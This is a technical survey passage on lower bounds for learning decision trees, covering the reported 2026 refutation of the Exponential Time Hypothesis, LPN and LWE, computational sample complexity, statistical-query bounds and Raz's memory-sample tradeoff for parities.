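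The lower bound for learning trees then depends on how hard Set-Cover is to approximate. Under randomized ETH, known results about Set-Cover give a lower bound of d^Ω̃(log log L) for trees with L = d leaves. One conjecture is that, for a wide range of k, no algorithm running in time N^o(k) can distinguish Set-Cover instances of size N that have a cover of k sets from those that need on the order of k ln N sets. If this is true, the lower bound rises to d^Ω(log L), which matches the running time of the Ehrenfeucht–Haussler algorithm.

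### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An instance of 3-SAT has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each an OR of up to three variables or their negations. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is the conjecture that this task takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

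On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n·log log n/√log n), which is 2^o(n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on October 16, without human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler versions of the argument, and Cook (2026) described another in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month later. These algorithms also refute randomized ETH, because a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomized one.

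OpenAI's algorithm won't make 3-SAT faster to solve in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. But ETH and the lower bounds that people derived from it concern the limit of large n.

The construction of Koch and colleagues is still correct, but their bound of d^Ω̃(log log L) has lost its premise. The bound itself may be true. Lance Fortnow makes this point about consequences of ETH in general in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, and the new algorithm does not by itself give a faster way to learn trees. Results with other premises fared differently:

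| Result for proper learners | Premise | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time learner that outputs trees of size d^(1+o(1)) (1996) | SAT has no randomized quasi-polynomial algorithm | stands |
| At least d^Ω̃(log log L) time (2022) | randomized ETH | premise false |
| At least d^Ω(log L) time (2022) | the Set-Cover conjecture | premise open, with less support |
| Finding a tree as small as the target is NP-hard, even with queries (2023) | none for the NP-hardness itself | stands |
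| A faster proper learner would approximate the nearest codeword problem better (2024) | none | stands |

Little is left of the case that Koch and colleagues made for the Set-Cover conjecture. The conjecture is logically separate from ETH, but the evidence they cited consists of lower bounds that assume ETH, and they thought the conjecture might one day be shown to follow from ETH.

A 2009 result by Michael Alekhnovich and colleagues rules out polynomial-time proper learning if SAT has no randomized subexponential algorithm. That assumption is now false if "subexponential" means 2^o(n), but it may still be true if the term means 2^(n^c) for some constant c < 1, because OpenAI's algorithm is slower than that for every such c.

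*Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* rules out polynomial-time algorithms for this task unless every NP problem has a randomized polynomial-time algorithm. The best known algorithms for 3-SAT, an NP problem, still take exponential time, but the result does not assume that this is necessary. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* extends the hardness to learners whose tree may be larger than the target by any constant factor. Neither result conflicts with the Ehrenfeucht–Haussler algorithm, because that algorithm may output a tree with d^O(log L) leaves.

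*Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* gives a reduction that holds whether or not ETH is true. It shows that any proper learner faster than Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm could be used to approximate a sparse version of the nearest codeword problem within a logarithmic factor. The best known efficient algorithms guarantee only a nearly linear factor. Anyone who doubts that so large an improvement is possible has a reason to think the 1989 algorithm is close to optimal for proper learning.

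### Whether the 3-SAT algorithm helps against LPN or LWE

LPN and LWE can both be written as 3-SAT instances, so the new algorithm applies to them, but the translation adds too many variables for it to help. For LPN with d = 100 and η = 0.1, about 190 examples are needed to identify the secret, and each label is a sum of about 50 secret bits. A condition in 3-SAT can involve only three variables, so the formula has to build up each sum in steps, nearly all of which need a new variable. That makes more than 9,000 variables for a 100-bit secret, not counting those that track the errors. In general the formula has on the order of d² variables, and a running time of 2^o(d²) does not guarantee an improvement on the 2^d of exhaustive search, let alone on 2^O(d/log d).

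The comparison is just as bad for sparse secrets. A secret with ten relevant bits out of a thousand contains 78 bits of unknown information, while a formula for the problem has thousands of variables. Fortnow gives the same explanation for why the algorithm yields nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman. LWE with a random matrix has the same difficulty, but uses numbers modulo q instead of bits.

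The ideas behind the algorithm might still work against LWE directly, without going through 3-SAT. Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, an exploratory document that ChatGPT wrote at the cryptographer Nigel Smart's prompting, derives such an attack on RingLWE with binary secrets. The derivation is unreviewed and depends on results from the new preprints. Even if it is right, the attack is subexponential only when the width W of the errors satisfies log W = o(√log n). The tree reduction uses errors of about √n, which are much wider.

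What happened to ETH is nevertheless a reason for caution about the stronger LWE assumption, which also rules out algorithms that run in time 2^o(n). Suppose that, as with 3-SAT, someone found an attack on LWE that takes 2^O(n·log log n/√log n) time. Vardi's theorem for weaker assumptions would still apply, because this attack is slower than 2^(n^β) for every β < 1. With β = 0.9, for example, learning trees with d leaves would still take more than d^((log d)^0.8/(log log d)^1.8) time.

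## From lower bounds on time to lower bounds on examples

The lower bounds so far apply to a learner's running time. They do not directly imply lower bounds on the number of examples, because a learner can spend a long time on a small sample. Agarwala and colleagues give two versions of their bound for trees that differ on this point.

Theorem 3, in the main text, is about two-layer neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's weights slightly after each example or small batch. According to the theorem, about d^h/ε² examples are enough for such a network to learn a tree of depth h, and if LPN is hard, d^Ω(h) examples "are in fact necessary". Theorem 14, in the appendix, gives a weaker lower bound of d^Ω(h) "time or examples". Elsewhere, the appendix cites Theorem 14 as proof that d^Ω(h) examples are necessary.

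### Why the stronger version fails

If computing time is unlimited, far fewer examples are enough. There are at most about 2^11,200 trees of depth 10 on 1000 bits. Suppose that a tenth of the labels are wrong and that the learner picks the tree that disagrees with the fewest labels. A tree with an error of 0.1 differs from the true tree on a tenth of inputs, and the learner can pick it only if at least half of the labels on those inputs are wrong. With m examples, this has probability at most 0.96^m. Multiplying by the number of trees shows that about 190,000 examples are enough to get the error below 0.1 with 99% probability. By comparison, d^h is 10^30.

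For fixed ε and η, exhaustive search needs on the order of 2^h log d examples. This is far below d^(ah) for any constant a > 0 once d is large, so the main-text version is false as a claim about all learners, whether or not LPN is hard.

The low-degree algorithm is a faster counterexample to the claim that a lower bound on time implies a similar lower bound on examples. On uniform inputs, it learns trees of depth h in time d^O(h), which matches the conjectured lower bound up to the constant in the exponent, but it needs a number of examples only polynomial in 2^h and log d.

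Agarwala and colleagues may have meant the claim only for networks trained by SGD. SGD does a limited amount of computation on each example, and for learners with that limit, a lower bound on time does imply a lower bound on the number of examples.

### Deriving a bound on examples

Suppose that learning takes time at least d^(ah) for some constant a > 0, as the sparse LPN conjecture implies for noisy labels. Suppose also that a particular learner runs in time at most d^b · m^c on m examples. Then d^b · m^c must be at least d^(ah), so

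m ≥ d^((ah − b)/c).

When h is large compared with b/a, this is about d^(ah/c). The running time grows as the sample size raised to the power c. A learner that reads each example a fixed number of times has c = 1, and one that compares every pair has c = 2. Solving m linear equations in m unknowns by ordinary elimination, as some kernel methods do, gives c = 3.

To see how quickly the bound weakens, take d = 1000, h = 10 and b = 1, and assume that learning takes at least d^(h/2) = 10^15 steps. (The conjecture does not specify a, so a = 1/2 is only an illustration.)

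| c | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 250 |
| 6 | 100 |

At c = 6 the bound is useless, since identifying even a 10-bit parity from noisy labels takes roughly 150 examples.

For any fixed b and c, though, the bound is still d^Ω(h) as h grows. The main-text claim therefore holds for noisy labels if it is restricted to learners whose running time is a fixed polynomial in m and d. The networks in Theorem 3 are such learners, because their width is polynomial in the number of examples. The d^h bound that Agarwala and colleagues call asymptotically tight is tight only up to a constant factor in the exponent. With a = 1/2 and c = 3, for example, the lower bound is about d^(h/6).

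The polynomial has to stay the same as h grows. Testing every parity of h bits needs only about h log d examples and takes time about m · d^h, which is polynomial in d for any fixed h.

### When the work per example grows with depth

Deeper trees may need larger networks, which take more steps per example. A learner that spends w steps on each example needs at least d^(ah)/w examples. Agarwala and colleagues used 32 · 2^h hidden units in their experiments with trees that have polynomials at the leaves. For d = 1000 and h = 10, such a network has about 33 million weights. If it uses each weight once per example, the 10^15 steps assumed above correspond to about 30 million examples, compared with 10^12 for a learner that spends d steps on each.

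A factor of 2^h does not change the form of the bound, because d^(ah)/2^h is still d^Ω(h). But a running time of d^(βh) per example lowers the bound to d^((a − β)h), which is trivial when β = a. Exhaustive search over parities and the low-degree algorithm both take this much time per example. A network with d^(ah) weights does too, so the argument does not rule out such a network learning from a small sample.

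The same happens if c grows in proportion to h. With c = h, the bound is only about d^a, however deep the tree is.

### Computational sample complexity

If h grows with d, the LPN conjecture implies that no polynomial-time learner exists for noisy trees of depth h, even with unlimited data. In *Computational Sample Complexity*, Decatur, Goldreich and Ron (1997) asked about a different situation, in which learning is fast from a large sample but not from a small one. They defined the computational sample complexity of a class as the number of examples sufficient to learn it in polynomial time.

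One motivating example is the class of DNF formulas with three terms. Finding such a formula that fits the data is NP-hard. The usual fast learner avoids the problem by fitting a formula from a larger class, an AND of conditions on up to three bits each. This takes on the order of d³ examples, but on the order of d would be enough if time were unlimited. Nobody had proved that fast learners need the extra examples.

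Decatur and colleagues proved such gaps for classes built for the purpose, assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. On some inputs, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, which no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. On the others, the labels gradually reveal the short seed that generates this function. A learner with unlimited time can work out the seed from a few pseudorandom labels, but a fast learner needs more examples, until it has seen enough of the seed. Adjusting how rarely the labels reveal the seed can make the gap any polynomial factor, even on uniform inputs.

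Noise alone can also make polynomial-time learners need many more examples than learners with unlimited time. For another of their classes, both kinds of learner need the same number of examples, up to a constant factor, when all the labels are correct. When a quarter of the labels are wrong, a learner with unlimited time needs only a constant factor more, but a polynomial-time learner needs nearly the square of the original number.

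### A gap for decision lists

These first constructions use polynomial-size circuits, which can be far more complicated than small trees. In *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning*, Servedio (1998) found a gap for decision lists, trees in which every internal node has a leaf as a child.

Each list in the class has a secret key made up of many short subkeys. To encrypt the subkeys, a one-way permutation is applied to each one. If the first part of an input doesn't match the encrypted subkeys, the label is 0. If it does, the position of the first 1 in the rest of the input selects one subkey and one bit of that subkey's encoding in an error-correcting code, and that bit is the label.

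A learner with unlimited time needs only one example with label 1, because it contains all the encrypted subkeys, which the learner can decrypt to find the whole list. If no such example turns up among 20/ε draws, always answering 0 is accurate enough. The learner therefore needs O(1/ε) examples.

A fast learner cannot decrypt anything, so it gets only one bit about one subkey from each matching example. Suppose its sample contains no bits for at least two thirds of the subkeys, but its hypothesis is accurate anyway. Evaluating the hypothesis on all the matching inputs gives every subkey's encoding with few errors overall, and the error-correcting code then recovers at least two thirds of the subkeys. The learner has therefore recovered at least a third of all subkeys without having seen any of their bits, so it has inverted the one-way permutation.

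Polynomial-time learners therefore need at least on the order of d^(1−τ)/ε examples, for any constant τ > 0, and about d/ε are enough. Servedio also constructed lists whose nodes test an AND of up to r bits, where the gap is between O(1/ε) and the order of d^r/ε examples.

The gap exists only because the learner knows that the target belongs to this special class. The class of all decision lists has VC dimension d + 1, so a learner for all of them needs on the order of d/ε examples even with unlimited time.

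### Sparse parities without noise

Noise-free sparse parities are a more natural class with a similar gap. About 85 examples are enough to identify ten relevant bits out of a thousand with 99% probability. Gaussian elimination needs slightly more than 1,000, because it solves for all thousand bits without using the fact that only ten are relevant. With m < d examples, it leaves at least 2^(d−m) parities that fit, and the learner still has to find the sparse one among them.

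A learner can use fewer examples but more time by picking s of the bits at random and running elimination on those alone. This takes slightly more than s examples and succeeds if the chosen bits include all the relevant ones, which happens with probability about (s/d)^k. The learner can reuse the same examples for every attempt.

| Method for d = 1000, k = 10 | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination on all bits | 1,010 | 1 attempt |
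| Elimination on 500 random bits | 520 | 1,100 attempts |
| Elimination on 200 random bits | 230 | 12 million attempts |
| Elimination on 100 random bits | 140 | 15 billion attempts |
| Matching pairs of five-bit parities | 85 | a list of 8 trillion parities |

With s = d^(1−1/k), an attempt succeeds with probability about 1/d, so the search takes polynomial time for every k. Klivans and Servedio give this bound of about d^(1−1/k) examples in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning of Decision Lists and Parities*. For d = 1000, that is 100 examples when k = 3 but about 500 when k = 10. Once k reaches log2 d, the method still needs about d/2 examples.

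For longer parities, the hardness of LPN makes a gap unavoidable. Take an LPN problem with a secret of d/2 bits and d examples, of which about √d have wrong labels. Linear algebra gives d/2 independent groups of examples whose inputs add up to zero. The secret cancels out in each group, so the sum of the group's labels equals the sum of its errors. Each group, written as d bits that mark its members, is therefore a noise-free example of a parity whose relevant positions are the wrong labels. A polynomial-time learner that could find parities of √d bits from d/2 noise-free examples would find all the errors, which would reveal the secret.

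This is LPN at a noise rate of about 1/√d, the range that Alekhnovich's encryption scheme relies on. If LPN is hard at this rate, polynomial-time learners need more than d/2 examples to learn parities of √d bits, even though on the order of √d · log d examples contain enough information to identify the parity.

### Trading examples for time in LPN

Extra examples help with dense LPN because they make it possible to sum fewer of them at a time. If the inputs of r examples add up to 1000…0, the sum of their labels is a noisy estimate of the first secret bit, with a bias of (1 − 2η)^r. The inputs of a random group add up to this string with probability 2^−d, so a suitable group probably exists once there are more than 2^d ways to choose r examples out of m.

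For d = 100 and η = 0.1, a learner with 200 examples has to use groups of about 24, which gives a bias of only 0.005. With 10,000 examples, groups of nine are enough, and the bias is 0.13. The 134 million examples in the earlier run of the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm contain about ten suitable groups of four, but finding them is itself hard. The algorithm therefore uses groups of eight, which it can find by sorting. Blum and colleagues point out that it chooses the groups without looking at the labels. The errors in each group are therefore still random, as the formula for the bias requires.

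A learner with too few examples can make more by adding together random groups of them. For instance, 150 examples give 11,175 pairs, and with η = 0.1 the label of each pair's sum is wrong with probability 0.18. These sums contain no new information, and their errors are not independent. If three examples have errors e1, e2 and e3, their three pairwise sums have errors e1 + e2, e2 + e3 and e1 + e3, which always add to 0 modulo 2. An algorithm designed for independent errors may fail on such data.

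Larger groups can be made to look like fresh examples. Lyubashevsky's algorithm uses this to work with only d^(1+ε) examples, though it takes somewhat longer to run. A lower bound on the time for dense LPN therefore implies very little about how many examples a learner needs if it has that much time.

For sparse parities, the case that matters for trees, no similar trade is known.

### Gaps that follow from NP-hardness

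All the gaps above depend on cryptographic assumptions or on the hardness of random problems. Such assumptions imply that P ≠ NP, but nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies any of them. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, proved a gap from the weaker assumption that NP ≠ RP, meaning that some NP problems have no polynomial-time randomized algorithm. They constructed a class with a VC dimension of 1 and the following properties:

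- With unlimited time, O(1/ε) examples are enough.
- If NP ≠ RP, no polynomial-time learner succeeds with O(log d) examples.
- With O(d/ε) examples, a learner succeeds in time O(d/ε).

The construction resembles Servedio's but replaces the encrypted key with a satisfiability problem. Each function in the class corresponds to one logical formula. An input consists of a formula and an index i. If the input formula matches the function's formula and is satisfiable, the label is bit i of an error-correcting encoding of the first satisfying assignment. Otherwise the label is 0. A decision tree with O(d) leaves can compute this by comparing the two formulas bit by bit, answering 0 at the first difference, and using the index to look up the label if they match.

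One example with label 1 reveals the formula, and a learner with unlimited time can then solve it. A fast learner with many examples can instead memorize the inputs with label 1 and answer 0 everywhere else, without solving the formula.

To prove the lower bound, Blanc and colleagues use a fast learner that needs only m examples to decide whether a given formula is satisfiable:

1. Draw m random indices and pair each with the formula. The correct labels are unknown, so try all 2^m possible strings of labels.
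2. For each string, run the learner and evaluate its hypothesis at every index.
3. Decode the results into an assignment and check whether it satisfies the formula.

If the formula is satisfiable, one of the strings is correct, and with that string the learner will probably produce an accurate hypothesis, which decodes to a satisfying assignment. If the formula is not satisfiable, no assignment can pass the check. The total time is about 2^m times the learner's running time. For m = 20 that is about a million runs. For m = O(log d) the total time is polynomial, which would contradict NP ≠ RP.

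The guessing also explains how the proof avoids a known obstacle. In 2008 Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed that certain standard reductions cannot derive the hardness of improper learning from NP-hardness unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Their result applies to learners that can use any polynomial number of examples. The reduction of Blanc and colleagues works only for learners that use few examples, because as m grows, trying all 2^m strings soon takes longer than solving the formula directly.

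NP ≠ RP is the weakest assumption that could give a gap of this kind. Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant observed in 1988 that if RP = NP, a polynomial-time learner can find a function that fits the data in almost any class that people study, so it needs only about as many examples as the VC dimension requires. The result of Blanc and colleagues would still hold if LPN had a fast algorithm, or even if one-way functions did not exist, as long as NP ≠ RP.

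Blanc and colleagues describe their result as the first gap in any field to follow from NP-hardness. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of open problems, discusses a 2014 bound for sparse linear regression that also starts from an NP-hard problem, under the slightly stronger assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly. But that bound covers only methods whose output is sparse, a restriction similar to requiring a learner to be proper, whereas Blanc and colleagues' result applies to any efficient predictor.

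The weak assumption gives a lower bound of only log d examples, far below the order of d known to be enough. Blanc and colleagues had closed this gap by assuming randomized ETH, under which a learner with δd examples, for some constant δ > 0, needs exponential time. The algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refutes randomized ETH, but a slightly weaker assumption may still hold. For example, if deciding the satisfiability of formulas d bits long takes time 2^(d^0.9), the same reduction shows that polynomial-time learners need on the order of d^0.9 examples.

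They also proved more generally that if some problem whose solutions take p(d) steps to check cannot be solved in less than 2^Ω(p(d)) time, then fast learners need on the order of p(d) examples. A 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^o(n) on n variables would not by itself refute the assumption that such a problem exists, because writing p steps of checking as a 3-SAT formula takes on the order of p log p variables, and 2^o(p log p) can still be larger than 2^p.

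On uniform inputs, the original class would be trivial, because a random input almost never contains the right formula. Blanc and colleagues therefore make the label depend on the index alone. The functions are then juntas on O(log d) bits in known positions, and the learner only has to fill in a table. Each example reveals one entry, so even a learner with unlimited time may need about d examples, and a lower bound of log d would not show a gap between fast learners and those with unlimited time. The general assumption with p(d) = d² does give a gap, because about d examples are enough in principle but fast learners need on the order of d².

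These results are about special sets of trees. As with Servedio's lists, learning all trees with O(d) leaves requires on the order of d examples even with unlimited time, so the lower bound of log d under NP ≠ RP adds nothing for that class.

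## Sample lower bounds that need no conjecture

The lower bounds on efficient learners in the earlier sections all depend on unproved assumptions. Researchers have proved strong bounds without such assumptions by restricting how a learner uses its data instead of how long it computes. These bounds apply to learners that receive only averages over the data, and to learners that receive every example but can store very little. They hold even for uniform inputs and correct labels, where the difficulty of learning trees is otherwise an open question.

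### Learning from averages

A statistical query (SQ) learner queries an oracle instead of seeing examples. Each query consists of a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The oracle returns some number within τ of the average of q over the data distribution. For instance, the learner can ask how often the first two bits are equal and the label is 1. If the true answer is 0.25 and τ is 0.01, the oracle may return anything from 0.24 to 0.26. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) calls an SQ learner efficient if it makes polynomially many queries, each with a tolerance of at least 1/poly(d).

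Michael Kearns introduced the model in the 1990s as a way to design algorithms that tolerate noise. With labels written as ±1, every query has the form

q(x, y) = a(x) + y·g(x),

where a(x) is the mean of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and g(x) is half their difference. Flipping each label with probability η multiplies the average of y·g(x) by 1 − 2η and leaves the average of a(x) unchanged. A learner with noisy data can therefore estimate the two averages separately and correct the one that involves the labels. It follows that any class an efficient SQ learner can handle is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels, as Reyzin (2020) explains in the survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*. The restriction is mild for most purposes, since Gollakota and Liang note that the model captures most known PAC algorithms for common classes.

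### The bound for parities

On uniform inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated. In ±1 form, the product χ_S(x)·χ_T(x) is the parity of the bits in exactly one of S and T, because every bit in both sets appears squared and so equals 1. This parity is +1 as often as −1, so its average is 0.

Suppose the target is one of N parities and the learner makes a query. The average of a(x) is the same for every target, so the query's expected value depends on the target only through the average of g(x)·χ_S(x), which is the Fourier coefficient of g for the set S. The squares of all the coefficients of g add up to the average of g², which is at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities have a coefficient above τ in absolute value. For every other parity, the average of a(x) is an acceptable answer, so an oracle that gives this answer rules out at most 1/τ² candidates.

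After Q such answers, at least N − Q/τ² candidates are left. Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so no hypothesis can have an error below 1/4 for both. To get below that error, the learner has to continue until only one candidate is left, which takes

Q ≥ (N − 1)·τ²

queries. Choosing queries at random hardly helps. If the target is a random one of the N parities, each query has a chance of at most 1/(N·τ²) of forcing the oracle to give a different answer.

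Avrim Blum and five colleagues proved a more general bound in 1994, for any class that contains many nearly uncorrelated functions. They called the largest number of such functions the SQ dimension of the class. If the SQ dimension is small, a learner can also predict the target at least slightly better than chance. The learner takes a largest possible set of nearly uncorrelated functions and asks how well each one agrees with the target. At least one must be correlated with the target, because otherwise the target could be added to the set, which is already as large as possible.

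In the proof, the oracle answers as it would if the labels were coin tosses. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020) explains that all SQ lower bounds are essentially bounds on distinguishing some distributions from others. Requiring a smaller error therefore does not increase the bound. The bound also applies to learners that need only do slightly better than chance, because one more query using such a learner's hypothesis would distinguish the labels from coin tosses.

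For d = 1000 and k = 10, N is 2.6 × 10^23. The last column below gives 1/τ², which is roughly the number of examples needed to estimate a single average to within τ.

| Tolerance τ | Queries needed, at least | Examples for one average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 × 10^19 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2.6 × 10^17 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2.6 × 10^11 | 10^12 |

Trees of depth 10 can compute all of these parities, so learning such trees takes at least as many queries as learning the parities. There are at least (d/k)^k parities on k bits, so when k is at most √d, an SQ learner for trees of depth k needs d^Ω(k) queries or a tolerance of d^−Ω(k). For trees with d leaves, the bound is d^Ω(log d). The low-degree algorithm uses only averages and makes d^O(log d) queries for fixed ε, so this bound is tight for SQ learners on uniform inputs, up to the constant in the exponent,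 with or without noise.

### What the tolerance means in examples

The average of m independent examples typically misses the true average by about 1/√m, so people usually treat a learner with m examples as an SQ learner with τ = 1/√m. The bound on queries then becomes

m · Q ≥ N, approximately.

A learner that computes a billion averages would need about 2.6 × 10^14 examples to find ten relevant bits out of a thousand. This figure is an interpretation of the statistical query (SQ) bound, because the proof allows an oracle to return the least helpful answer within the tolerance. Real averages have random errors, which contain information about the individual examples.

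A learner can even use exact averages over a fixed sample to reconstruct the whole sample. Suppose it can query only averages over 1,010 noise-free examples of 1,000 bits each. It asks what fraction of the inputs start with 0, then what fractions start with 00 and with 10, and so on. At each length, at most 1,010 different beginnings occur in the sample, so about a million queries reveal every input. Another 1,010 queries reveal the labels, and Gaussian elimination finds the parity. The formula with m = 1,010 would have required 2.6 × 10^20 queries. This method would fail with a true SQ oracle. Under the uniform distribution, the fraction of inputs with a given beginning quickly falls below the tolerance as the beginning gets longer, and the oracle can then answer 0.

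Reyzin describes a theorem by Ke Yang that bounds the number of examples needed by a narrower group of learners, those that use "honest" statistical queries. For each query, the oracle draws a fresh sample and returns the query's exact average over it. Whatever sample sizes it chooses, such a learner must use a total number of examples at least on the order of the SQ dimension, which is on the order of 10^23 for our ten bits out of a thousand. The theorem does not cover learners that reuse a sample, such as exhaustive search, which can compute an average for each of the 2.6 × 10^23 candidates from the same 85 noise-free examples.

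### Algorithms that use individual examples

Gaussian elimination is the simplest proof that the SQ bound does not apply to all learners. There are 2^1000 parities of 1000 bits, so an SQ learner with tolerance 0.001 needs about 10^295 queries to learn them all. Elimination needs slightly more than 1,000 examples and takes less than a second. It uses each correct label as an exact equation, whereas an SQ learner receives only averages over many examples, which do not preserve the equations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls parities the canonical example of this difference.

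Elimination fails when labels are noisy, and for several years every known noise-tolerant algorithm could be rewritten with statistical queries. Blum and colleagues then found an exception, an LPN algorithm that learns parities over the first O(log d · log log d) bits in polynomial time. There are d^O(log log d) of these parities, too many for an efficient SQ learner, so the SQ bound can overstate the difficulty of learning from noisy labels.

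Take d = 65,536, so that log2 d · log2 log2 d = 64. An SQ learner with a tolerance of 1/512, which corresponds to about 262,000 examples, needs at least 7 × 10^13 queries to learn parities of the first 64 bits. With four blocks of 16 bits, the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm starts from 262,144 noisy examples. At η = 0.1, it can then find each quarter of the secret by testing 65,536 settings on a few thousand sums. (Prange's method is faster still at this size and noise rate, but it does not stay polynomial as d grows.)

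Reyzin calls this class of parities "admittedly artificial", since the learner knows in advance which few bits might matter. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut when the relevant bits can be anywhere in the input, as they can in a decision tree. Gregory Valiant's algorithm for sparse LPN takes time d^(0.8k) with a small sample, whereas an SQ learner with a correspondingly high tolerance needs nearly d^k queries. The algorithm therefore improves on SQ learning, but only by a constant factor in the exponent.

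Blum and colleagues also studied queries that involve several examples at once. For instance, a learner might ask how often two random inputs have an even number of 1s in common and also have the same label. They proved that any class learnable with queries about groups of up to O(log d) examples is also learnable, at least slightly better than chance, with ordinary queries. Their own algorithm also adds up groups of this size, but it searches a large sample for groups whose inputs cancel, and such groups are far too rare to affect an average over random groups.

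### Learners with little memory

A learner with little memory may read every bit of every example. But the examples arrive in a stream, and once one has passed, the learner has only what it stored. It can always wait for new examples from the same distribution.

Elimination on noise-free examples takes (d + 1)² bits of memory, according to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017). A learner can also try all 2^d parities in turn, testing each on new examples. This takes little more than d bits of memory but an exponential number of examples. Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Stefan Wager conjectured in 2015 that every learner needs either roughly d² bits of memory or an exponential number of examples.

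Raz proved the conjecture, with somewhat smaller constants, in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016). Any learner with fewer than d²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples to find the parity, even though all the labels are correct. More exactly, for every c < 1/20 there is some α > 0 such that a learner with c·d² bits and 2^(αd) examples succeeds with probability at most O(2^(−αd)). The theorem does not specify α, but the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) gives the number of examples as 2^(d/25), which is about a trillion for d = 1000.

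Steinhardt and colleagues had proposed that a learner needs either d²/4 bits of memory or 2^(d/4) examples, and Raz explains why that bound is too strong. After r steps, Gaussian elimination can arrange its equations so that the first r columns form an identity matrix, which it does not need to store. That leaves about r·(d − r) bits, which is at most d²/4. With 2^(d/4) examples, a learner can use less memory by keeping only inputs that end in about d/4 zeros. The remaining problem has 3d/4 unknown bits and takes 9d²/64 bits of memory.

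For d = 1000, Raz's threshold is 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. Even very small neural networks need more memory than this. The table covers networks with one hidden layer and counts only their weights, at 32 bits each.

| Stored for d = 1000 | Bits |
|---|---|
| One unit connected to every input | 32,032 |
| Raz's threshold, d²/25 | 40,000 |
| Network with two hidden units | 64,160 |
| Elimination in its compact form | 250,000 |
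| Ordinary elimination | 1,002,001 |
| Network with 100 hidden units | 3,200,000 |
| Network with 32 · 2^10 hidden units | 1,050,000,000 |

The last network has the width that Agarwala and colleagues' formula gives for trees of depth 10. Its weights take up as much space as a million examples, so Raz's theorem gives no sample lower bound for it. The theorem becomes relevant for longer inputs. A network with w hidden units has about d·w weights, which take up 32·d·w bits. This is below the theorem's memory threshold of d²/25 when w is less than d/800, or fewer than 1,250 hidden units for inputs of a million bits.

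### How the proof works

Raz models the learner as a branching program, a network of nodes with one layer for each step. Each node stands for one possible state of the memory, so a learner with b bits has at most 2^b nodes per layer. Each node has one arrow for each possible example, leading to a node in the next layer. The arrows can follow any rule, however hard to compute, so the model limits only the memory and the number of examples.

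The main idea is easiest to see for learners that store only equations about the secret. With d = 1000, 40,000 bits of memory and a stream of 2^40 examples, such a learner must reach a node at which it stores 200 independent equations before it can reach the answer. We choose one such node, with its specific 200 equations, in advance.

To get there, the learner has to collect these equations, or combinations of them, one at a time. A new example brings it closer only if the input is a sum of two parts, one a combination of inputs in memory and the other a combination of inputs from the chosen node. Each part can take at most 2^200 values, so at most 2^400 of the 2^1000 possible inputs qualify, and the chance of drawing one is at most 2^−600. This has to happen 200 times. There are at most 2^8,000 ways to choose the steps at which it happens, so the learner reaches the chosen node with probability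 at most

2^8,000 · (2^−600)^200 = 2^−112,000.

The whole program has at most 2^40,040 nodes. Their probabilities sum to less than 2^−71,000, so the learner almost certainly never knows 200 equations.

A learner can store things other than equations, such as counts. Raz showed that an equation-storing program can simulate any other program closely enough, using 2^Θ(d²) times as many nodes. The proof still works despite this increase because the original program has at most 2^(c·d²) nodes, for a small enough c.

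Later proofs avoid the simulation. In *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning*, Lyu, Tal and colleagues (2023) outline a version that tracks how likely each secret is, given the current content of the memory. To answer correctly, the learner has to reach a node where a relatively small set of secrets has most of the probability. The proof measures how similar the current probabilities are to those at one such node. A random example rules out about half of the secrets, nearly always evenly, which leaves the similarity unchanged. With probability 2^−Ω(d), the example splits the secrets unevenly and the similarity can double. Reaching the node takes a number of doublings proportional to d, so the probability of reaching it is again 2^−Ω(d²).

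### Sparse parities and trees

*Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities* (Kol, Raz and Tal, 2016) extended the result to secrets with only k ones. If k is at most a small constant fraction of d, a learner needs either Ω(d·k) bits of memory or 2^Ω(k) examples. If k is at most d^0.9, it needs either Ω(d·k^0.99) bits of memory or k^Ω(k) examples.

A tree with 2^k leaves can compute any of these parities, so the same bounds apply to learning trees. They also apply to improper learners, because a hypothesis close to a parity is close to only one, and a branching program can find that parity since its computing power is unlimited. For trees with d leaves, k is log2 d, so a learner with less than about d·(log d)^0.99 bits of memory needs d^Ω(log log d) examples. This is more than any polynomial but much less than the d^Ω(log d) that the SQ bound suggests.

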